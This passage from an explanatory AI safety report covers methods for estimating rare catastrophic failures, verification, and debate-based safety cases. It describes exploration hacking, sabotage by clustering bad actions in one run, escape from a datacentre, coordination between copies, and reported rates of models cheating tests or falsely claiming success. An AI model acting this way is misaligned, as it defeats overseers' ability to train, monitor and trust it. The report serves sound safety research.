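
The simplest version of ARC's proposal approximates the activations at one layer with a normal distribution, uses that to calculate the best approximation for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the detector's output. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips would predict a match only half the time.

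ARC has since made progress on a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic feedforward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method tracks cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The method updates them layer by layer without running any samples through the network.

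For a network of width n and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the depth is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and ε is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as events became rarer. The estimate is also differentiable, so developers could use it directly in training.

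The hospital's model has trained weights, though, and nobody can write down the distribution of its messages as a simple formula. ARC warns in its proposal that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its risk. An accurate method for every network is also probably infeasible, because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

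ARC uses a logical formula made of many clauses to illustrate what might still be possible. If each clause is true for 7/8 of the possible assignments, and the clauses are independent, then 100 clauses are all true for about 1.6 assignments in a million. This estimate is sensible for a random formula but may be badly wrong for one chosen deliberately. ARC therefore hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it during training, using the same information that shapes the model. If that information was enough for training to produce a dangerous trigger, it should also be enough to make the estimate reflect the trigger. This is still a research plan, and the 2026 result covers only the starting point, the estimate for a random network.

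### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues have a method that already works on full-size language models. A query that gets a safe answer on one attempt may still get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts, and they call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A test that records only whether each answer was safe discards this information.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. The forecast first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

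ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Setting the fraction to 1/n and solving for the probability gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, and Q(n) rises towards 1. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the highest probability of any query is one in 10,000. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore reduces −ln Q(n) by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will also reduce it by a third.

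| Queries | −ln Q(n) | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see only safe answers. Yet among 100,000 queries of the same kind, the developer should expect one query that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. The forecast also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer if users send each query once. This chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

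Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using two Claude models and the corresponding base models, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The other 28 percent of forecasts must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

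The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. This supports concentrating on the near misses, because a curve that fits the typical query can fit the most dangerous ones badly.

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but attackers who adapt to the model's answers break this assumption. The forecast also relies on only ten scores, so another test set could give a noticeably different line. It can miss a conditional failure completely, because the near misses in a test that lacks the trigger may be unrelated to that failure.

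Measuring small elicitation probabilities can also take a lot of computation. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful text, which takes only one run to calculate. This shortcut doesn't work for an agent that deletes the backups after a long series of actions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* presents a method that reduces the computation for complete answers to a fixed query. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method alters a model's activations to make harmful answers common, then reweights the results to recover the original model's probability.

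### Bounds over nearby distributions

A forecast may be wrong even if its assumptions hold. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) instead prove an upper bound on the expected loss for every distribution within a distance ρ of the training distribution. This is between an average-case and a worst-case guarantee, since it limits the average loss under the worst of those distributions.

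The distance is the lowest average value of c needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving inputs, where c is usually the square of how far an input moves. With ρ = 0.01, an adversary could move every input by a squared distance of 0.01, or one input in a hundred by a squared distance of 1. Some of the resulting inputs may never have appeared in training.

Let L(z) be the model's loss on input z, and let zᵢ be the training examples. For any penalty γ ≥ 0, the following holds with high probability over the choice of training examples:

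highest expected loss within ρ ≤ γρ + average over i of max_z [L(z) − γc(z, zᵢ)] + sampling error.

For each training example, the adversary looks for a changed version that maximizes the loss minus γ times the size of the change. If γ is 2, ρ is 0.01 and this penalized loss averages 0.03, the expected loss is at most 2 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.05, plus the sampling error, for any deployment distribution within distance ρ of the training distribution.

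If every catastrophe has a loss of at least 1, the bound also limits where catastrophes can be. Suppose the sampling error is negligible and some catastrophic input lies at an average squared distance of d from the training distribution. The adversary can move a fraction 0.01/d of the inputs onto it, which makes the expected loss at least 0.01/d. Since the bound caps the expected loss at 0.05, d must be at least 0.2. But catastrophes may exist further away, and the bound allows them in up to 5 percent of cases, a rate no hospital could accept for its backups.

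To calculate the bound, developers must find the adversary's best move exactly or almost exactly. Sinha and colleagues show that this is easy if the loss changes smoothly with the input and γ is large enough. The need for a large γ limits the method to small or moderate shifts. For networks with the common ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, finding the best move is NP-hard. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a classifier of handwritten digits stayed at least 99 percent accurate on normal test images, and training took five to ten times as long as usual.

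Sinha and colleagues caution that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. The sampling error grows with √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. With a billion parameters and a million examples, this is about 32 before constant factors, so the bound is useless if the loss can't exceed 1. Developers can avoid this term by applying the bound to a fixed set of test examples, but then it covers only distributions close to those examples.

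Choosing a distance measure is an added problem for text. "Archive the backups" and "delete the backups" differ by one word, while two harmless requests may have no words in common. A bound over nearby distributions is useful only if the distance reflects the shifts that the hospital expects.

### Proving that no input fails

Verification aims to prove the strictest guarantee, that no input in a stated set S leads to a catastrophic output. Checking inputs one by one is rarely practical. A form with 40 yes-or-no fields can be filled in more than a trillion ways, and checking them all at a thousand per second would take about 35 years.

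Verifiers therefore check many inputs at once. Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, part of a network computes max(0, 2x − y), and the network deletes a file only if the result exceeds 3. The result is at most 2, so no input in this set causes a deletion. A verifier can use the ranges for one layer to compute the ranges for the next.

The ranges become less precise as they pass through the layers. If a later layer subtracts a value from an identical copy, the answer is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −2 to 2. The same loss of information undermines ARC's layer-by-layer estimates. In verification this imprecision is safe, because the verifier may fail to prove a true claim but won't prove a false one.

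Christiano connects this to adversarial training by imagining an adversary that can choose any values within the ranges, even combinations that no real input produces. If this adversary cannot cause a failure, no real input can either.

In 2018, he identified two obstacles to verification. The first is specification, because the verifier needs a formal definition of a catastrophe and nobody knows how to write one for "harms a patient". The second is complexity, because proofs about large networks can take an enormous amount of computation. He thought complexity might be manageable if developers trained the model to be easy to verify and needed only a simple property that it satisfied by a wide margin. Specification seemed to him more likely to make verification unworkable.

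Developers could train a slow, careful model to predict which outputs the overseer would call catastrophic, then use it as the specification and prove that the fast model never produces such an output. The slow model can use a lot of compute because it is not needed in deployment. But if it misjudges an input, the fast model can make the same mistake despite the proof.

Christiano hoped that amplification could help here too. Starting with a trusted model of one person, developers could build a trusted model of that person working with assistants, verify a faster model against it, and repeat. They would still need another way to trust the first model, perhaps by limiting it to a narrow range of questions.

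Shah accepted that verification could in theory transfer a guarantee from one model to another, but expected it to require too much computation in practice. Most techniques assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, but an overseer model would be slow. Christiano replied that a specification faster than the model would not help much, since the verifier has to analyse the model anyway. If the specification takes somewhat more computation than the model, verification should take only somewhat more as well.

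Shah then suspected that he had been imagining a very fast model. He still thought a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the ratio would increase in complex environments. Christiano was not sure that this holds in general, because verification might add little to the computation needed for training if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn.

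The answer to their disagreement depends on the property. "Never send a deletion command" is easy to define, and a model can satisfy it without giving up much useful work. "Never mislead a doctor" requires judgement about every answer, so Shah's worry about losing useful work applies fully. Neither of them offered a proof or an experiment that settles how this loss grows.

Verification results up to 2026 fit this pattern. In 2017, researchers used a verifier called Reluplex to prove properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden units, and a typical property concerned the advice it gave when another aircraft was within a certain range of positions and speeds. More recent verifiers can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that small changes to one picture do not change its label. Such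 a proof covers a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Nobody has published a proof that a frontier language model gives no catastrophic answer to any message it could receive. For now, the hospital would do better to put a small conventional program between the model and the backups and prove that the program rejects every deletion command. That proof would not depend on what the model has learned, but it would cover only commands that pass through the program.

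| Method | What it assumes | What it outputs | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A known input distribution and a search that can reach failing inputs | An estimated failure probability, sometimes zero | Failures whose triggers the search cannot produce |
| Activation extrapolation | An approximation of how activations vary and combine | An estimated failure probability | Failures that depend on structure missing from the approximation |
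| Estimation with cumulants | So far, a wide random network and normally distributed inputs | An estimated average output or event probability | Risks created by training, until the method covers trained networks |
| Forecasting from near misses | The same distribution in testing and deployment, and a regular pattern among the highest scores | The highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries | Triggers unrelated to the near misses in the test |
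| Distributionally robust bound | A smooth loss and a distance that reflects real shifts | An upper bound on expected loss for every distribution within ρ | Catastrophes rare enough to fit within the bound, and larger shifts |
| Verification | A formal specification, a stated set S and a network simple enough to analyse | A proof for every input in S, a counterexample or no answer | Inputs outside S and harms missing from the specification |

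## Combining both kinds of evidence in a safety argument

A hospital that has collected test results, search results and failure estimates still needs an argument that this evidence is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. Safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In 2025, Buhl and three colleagues at AISI sketched a safety case for a model trained by debate. Many of its details are hypothetical, and they did not think current techniques could make it convincing. It is still a good worked example because it separates the steps that average-case evidence can support from those it cannot.

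### A research agent in an offline datacentre

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy, the oracle, answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send the agent a question and let it use the machines as it likes for about 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human work. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

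The model trains by debate and continues to do so during deployment, with debates about whether each action is the right next step. Once the paper is finished, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If one debate misses a false paper a tenth of the time, five independent debates would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the paper relies on something that the judges always get wrong, all five will miss it.

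The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could do much better with a different policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate in deployment below ε, a limit set somewhere above ε′.
4. The deployment can tolerate an error rate of ε.

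Developers cannot establish ε′ by checking the agent's answers directly, because debate is used when answers are too hard to check that way. Buhl therefore compares debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. The developers would have to prove that the debate protocol (here, prover-estimator debate) gives nearly the same answers as this process. They would also have to show that the process itself is mostly right, which it may not be if judges make systematic mistakes. A debater might also use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another elsewhere, which prover-estimator debate does not penalise.

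### Exploration hacking

A debater can learn from a strategy only after trying it. In exploration hacking, a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose most of Alice's false claims, but he doesn't want people to learn about it. He never raises it and wins half his debates. His reward stops improving, so he appears to have finished learning. If the objection would let him win nine debates in ten, he is far from his best strategy, and the limit ε′ does not apply, because it holds only near equilibrium.

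The claim about equilibrium therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward. This is better defined than showing that a model is not scheming, since the developers only have to establish whether the model could get more reward. But the guarantee is useful only if the reward is accurate, because otherwise more exploration may lead the debaters to more ways of exploiting it.

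Buhl lists several ways to look for unclaimed reward. A trusted model could make many attempts at a debate, and its best attempt would suggest how much improvement to expect from further training. The developers could also freeze Alice and train Bob to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was not exploration hacking, but the same thing would happen if Bob were holding back too. Finally, they could train models to hold back and see which countermeasures work on them.

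None of these is a guarantee yet. Buhl calls this a major gap and expects that developers will need new methods of looking inside models. Training might also settle on a mediocre strategy without deception, and the sketch has no good evidence against that either.

### The regret bound with an imperfect training signal

Christiano's regret bound of O(ρk√T) assumes a perfect training objective. Debate provides one that may leave a fraction ε′ of decisions wrong, so Buhl suggests extending the bound to

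O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

As before, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, and T is the number of decisions. The ρk√T term covers losses during learning. The ρε′T term covers mistakes that remain after learning because the training signal does not correct them. Up to ε′T decisions may be wrong, and each can cause a loss as large as ρ.

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.1 percent, and leaving out the constant factors, the two terms are as follows.

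| Decisions (T) | Cost of learning, ρk√T | Cost of uncorrected errors, ρε′T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 1 billion |

The loss per decision from learning shrinks as the deployment goes on, but the loss from uncorrected errors stays at a thousandth of a unit per decision. Faster retraining reduces only the loss from learning. If a single action can destroy everything of value, the ρε′T term is large enough to permit such an action after a thousand decisions.

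### Counting bad actions

For the tolerance claim, Buhl treats each remaining error as the worst action the agent could take, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. She then asks how many bad actions an unacceptable outcome requires, and calls this number Z. The outcomes she considers are false research, malicious code hidden in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the datacentre, but the sketch works through only the first.

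The sketch describes the calculation without numbers. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1 percent of its actions are bad. It then takes one bad action per run on average.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance per run if errors are independent | Highest possible chance if errors can cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

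If sabotage takes five bad actions and errors are independent, a single run is quite safe, with a 0.4 percent chance of five or more bad actions. But a datacentre that completes two runs a day for a year has about a 93 percent chance of at least one run with that many bad actions. Reducing the error rate to 0.01 percent lowers the chance to about one in 13 million per run, or one in 18,000 over the year.

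The last column shows how much of this depends on errors being independent. An agent that takes five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others has an error rate of 0.1 percent, but it succeeds in 20 percent of runs. In general, an error rate of ε over n actions guarantees only that the chance of Z or more bad actions is at most nε/Z, unless the developers know something about how the errors occur together. An agent that wants to sabotage research would have good reason to concentrate its bad actions in the same run.

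The agent could also spread its bad actions over several runs, with one in each. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with the reset. Buhl adds that copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages, because they reason the same way and could arrive at the same plan. Z may also fall over time if online training makes the agent more capable. A long series of misleading but technically true statements might do the damage without the judges counting any as an error.

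### What fails when the stakes are high

If one action is enough to cause a catastrophe, Z is 1 and the tolerance claim fails by definition. The claim about online training also fails, because retraining would come too late to stop a model that had behaved well only to reach deployment. The claims about equilibrium and ε′ may still hold, but an error rate of 0.1 percent is far above the hospital's limit of one in a hundred million for catastrophes.

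Buhl proposes some ways to extend the case but is "far from confident" in them. One is to hold debates about candidate actions before the model takes one. This might keep the error rate at ε without waiting for real mistakes, and generating many candidates might lower the loss further. She thinks this approach could repair the claim about online training but only part of the tolerance claim.

How much a separate check helps depends on how the system chooses among candidates. A check that catches 99 percent of bad candidates reduces an error rate of 0.1 percent to one in 100,000. But if the system generates 1,000 candidates at that original error rate, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is bad before the check. If the system picks the candidate that the judge scores highest, it will pick a bad one whenever the judge overrates it enough to rank it first. The agent that learned to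 delete backups to free up disk space failed in the same way.

Another proposal is to find "bad contexts", situations in which the model would answer differently than it does in training. A method for finding them would help detect exploration hacking, and might also generate training data similar enough to deployment to remove most of the distribution shift. This is the most promising extension for the hospital because it looks for the failure directly instead of relying on a low average to rule it out. It resembles the search that relaxed adversarial training requires, so it faces the same obstacle when a trigger is as hard to produce as the factors of RSA-2048.

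Buhl also hopes that judges are better at catching severe errors than minor ones, so that whatever they miss is inconsequential. This is plausible for honest mistakes, since a reviewer is more likely to notice an order to delete a database than a slightly misleading summary of it. But with ε′ at 0.1 percent, the hospital can meet its target only if no more than one in 100,000 of the remaining errors is catastrophic. The hope seems least plausible when a model is trying to do harm, since it could write a backup script with a fatal bug that looks like an ordinary oversight.

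### Errors where reviewers do not look

The sketch has a more immediate use, because some consequential work might be low-stakes if developers confine the system carefully enough. Buhl's example is alignment research by early systems, which could help make later, more dangerous systems safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which shares three authors with the debate sketch, explains how this research could go wrong even if the agents doing it are not trying to sabotage anything.

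The agents' research contributes to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If this estimate is too high, the developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Later experiments corrected physicists' belief in the aether, but alignment researchers cannot safely test their assessment by deploying a model that might be dangerous.

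Training on human approval also changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent's work contains 1,000 errors and reviewers can recognise 900 of them. Training might remove all 900, leaving 100 that the reviewers cannot see. The reviewers would then find nothing wrong with the work and may conclude that it is perfect. Some of the errors may also be unlike any a person would make. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

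Models already misreport their work when they cannot do it. According to developer figures cited in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on such tasks in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the paper is concerned about later agents doing work that is harder to check. It supports this concern with an argument about incentives, not a measured rate of undetected errors.

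Even correct research can lead to a wrong assessment. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that the next model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5 percent. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions, and so are their human reviewers.

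Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, and does not have a good way to combine many uncertain judgements that depend on one another, as a safety assessment must. Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal this dependence. Suppose one paper's error depends on a coin toss, another's on a second toss, and a third's on whether the two tosses match. Every pair of errors looks independent, although any two determine the third.

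The criticism applies mainly to ε′, because that limit depends on judges being right about the individual steps. It also weakens the bad-action count wherever the count relies on errors being independent. It affects the assumption about severity less, since the sketch already treats every undetected error as the worst possible.

The debate sketch contains a partial reply. Buhl suggests adding arguments based on behavioural tests and on the model's internals, so that the case could be decent even if each argument has flaws. Three independent arguments, each with a 10 percent chance of failure, would all fail only once in a thousand cases. The later paper does not reject this approach, but it requires developers to work out how the arguments depend on one another. It suggests Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how one uncertain claim affects the probability of others. It also proposes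 that an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check properly.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* regards online training as a promising way to keep performance steady when inputs change. It also accepts that breaking up a task is useful if people can judge the pieces better than the whole. How often this is true of alignment research is an open question, which researchers could study using tasks that experts can check but non-experts cannot.

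### What developers require

AI companies have begun to write arguments of this kind for their own models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes a full safety case as "an aspirational north star" for this documentation, and acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

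The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical guidelines. Under the guidelines, developers should clean training data and penalise models that exploit the test environment, so that training does not reward cheating. They should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model may learn to hide it. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes using models from the training run, keep records that an agent cannot alter, and monitor its actions live. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

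杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes the organisational side: several senior leaders should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. Their performance reviews should consider the safety case and how they respond to incidents. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time allowed, the run should pause automatically.

Sandboxes, live monitoring and automatic pauses mostly reduce what a bad action can do or how long it can continue, so they lower ρ and k. Not rewarding cheating improves the training signal. Tracking whether models recognise tests helps establish whether good test results will carry over to deployment. A developer who does all this has a better average-case argument and a safer setting, but still needs separate evidence about rare failures.

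By November, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's own process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's models now need a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. It says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on containment at that stage. As models gain wider access in deployment, it has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls. The evidence about the model itself therefore has to be strongest once the model leaves the sandbox.

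OpenAI has also invited four outside organisations to assess its safeguards, as a complement to its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged subversion, whether strong tests can elicit it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A clean record is weaker evidence if monitors miss attempts. If they would catch only half, the 3/N upper bound on the rate of attempts doubles to 6/N. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

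In sketches of safety cases published in 2024, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. Such a bound is a worst-case guarantee in the n-use sense. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a requirement in Anthropic's policy for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. According to the same comparison, Google DeepMind planned to have governance bodies review and approve its response whenever a model reached an alert threshold.

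In all these arrangements, the developer largely decides what counts as enough evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. It leaves open who would enforce the limits.

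### A checklist for the gaps

An organisation reviewing a safety case can go through the following gaps one at a time.

| Gap in the average-case argument | Tool | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have held back during training | Exploration guarantee | The method catches models that another team has secretly trained to hold back, and finds no substantial unclaimed reward in this one |
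| Judges may share a blind spot | Adversarial testing of the overseer | A low miss rate on planted severe errors, including disguised ones, measured separately from the miss rate on minor errors |
| The failure may be too rare to appear in training | Adversarial training, then a tail estimate | A fresh search of a size fixed in advance finds nothing, and an estimator that has worked on known rare failures gives a figure well below the limit |
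| Nobody may be able to produce the trigger | Relaxed adversarial training and inspection of the model's internals | The method finds planted triggers that it was not told about, and latent attacks kept out of training find no failure |
| The model may behave well only in tests | Tests that suppress the model's awareness of being tested | The failure rate stays the same when the model no longer believes that it is in a test |
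| Bad actions may add up | Isolation between runs, and checks by a differently trained model | Agents instructed to coordinate cannot do so, and the risk is acceptable even at the nε/Z limit |
| One action may be irreversible | Restricted permissions and a verified program between the model and the system | A proof that the program rejects every forbidden command, a test that no other route exists, and a successful recovery drill |
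| Several pieces of evidence may share an assumption | A map of dependencies, reviewed by outsiders | The case still holds when the reviewers drop any one of the shared assumptions |
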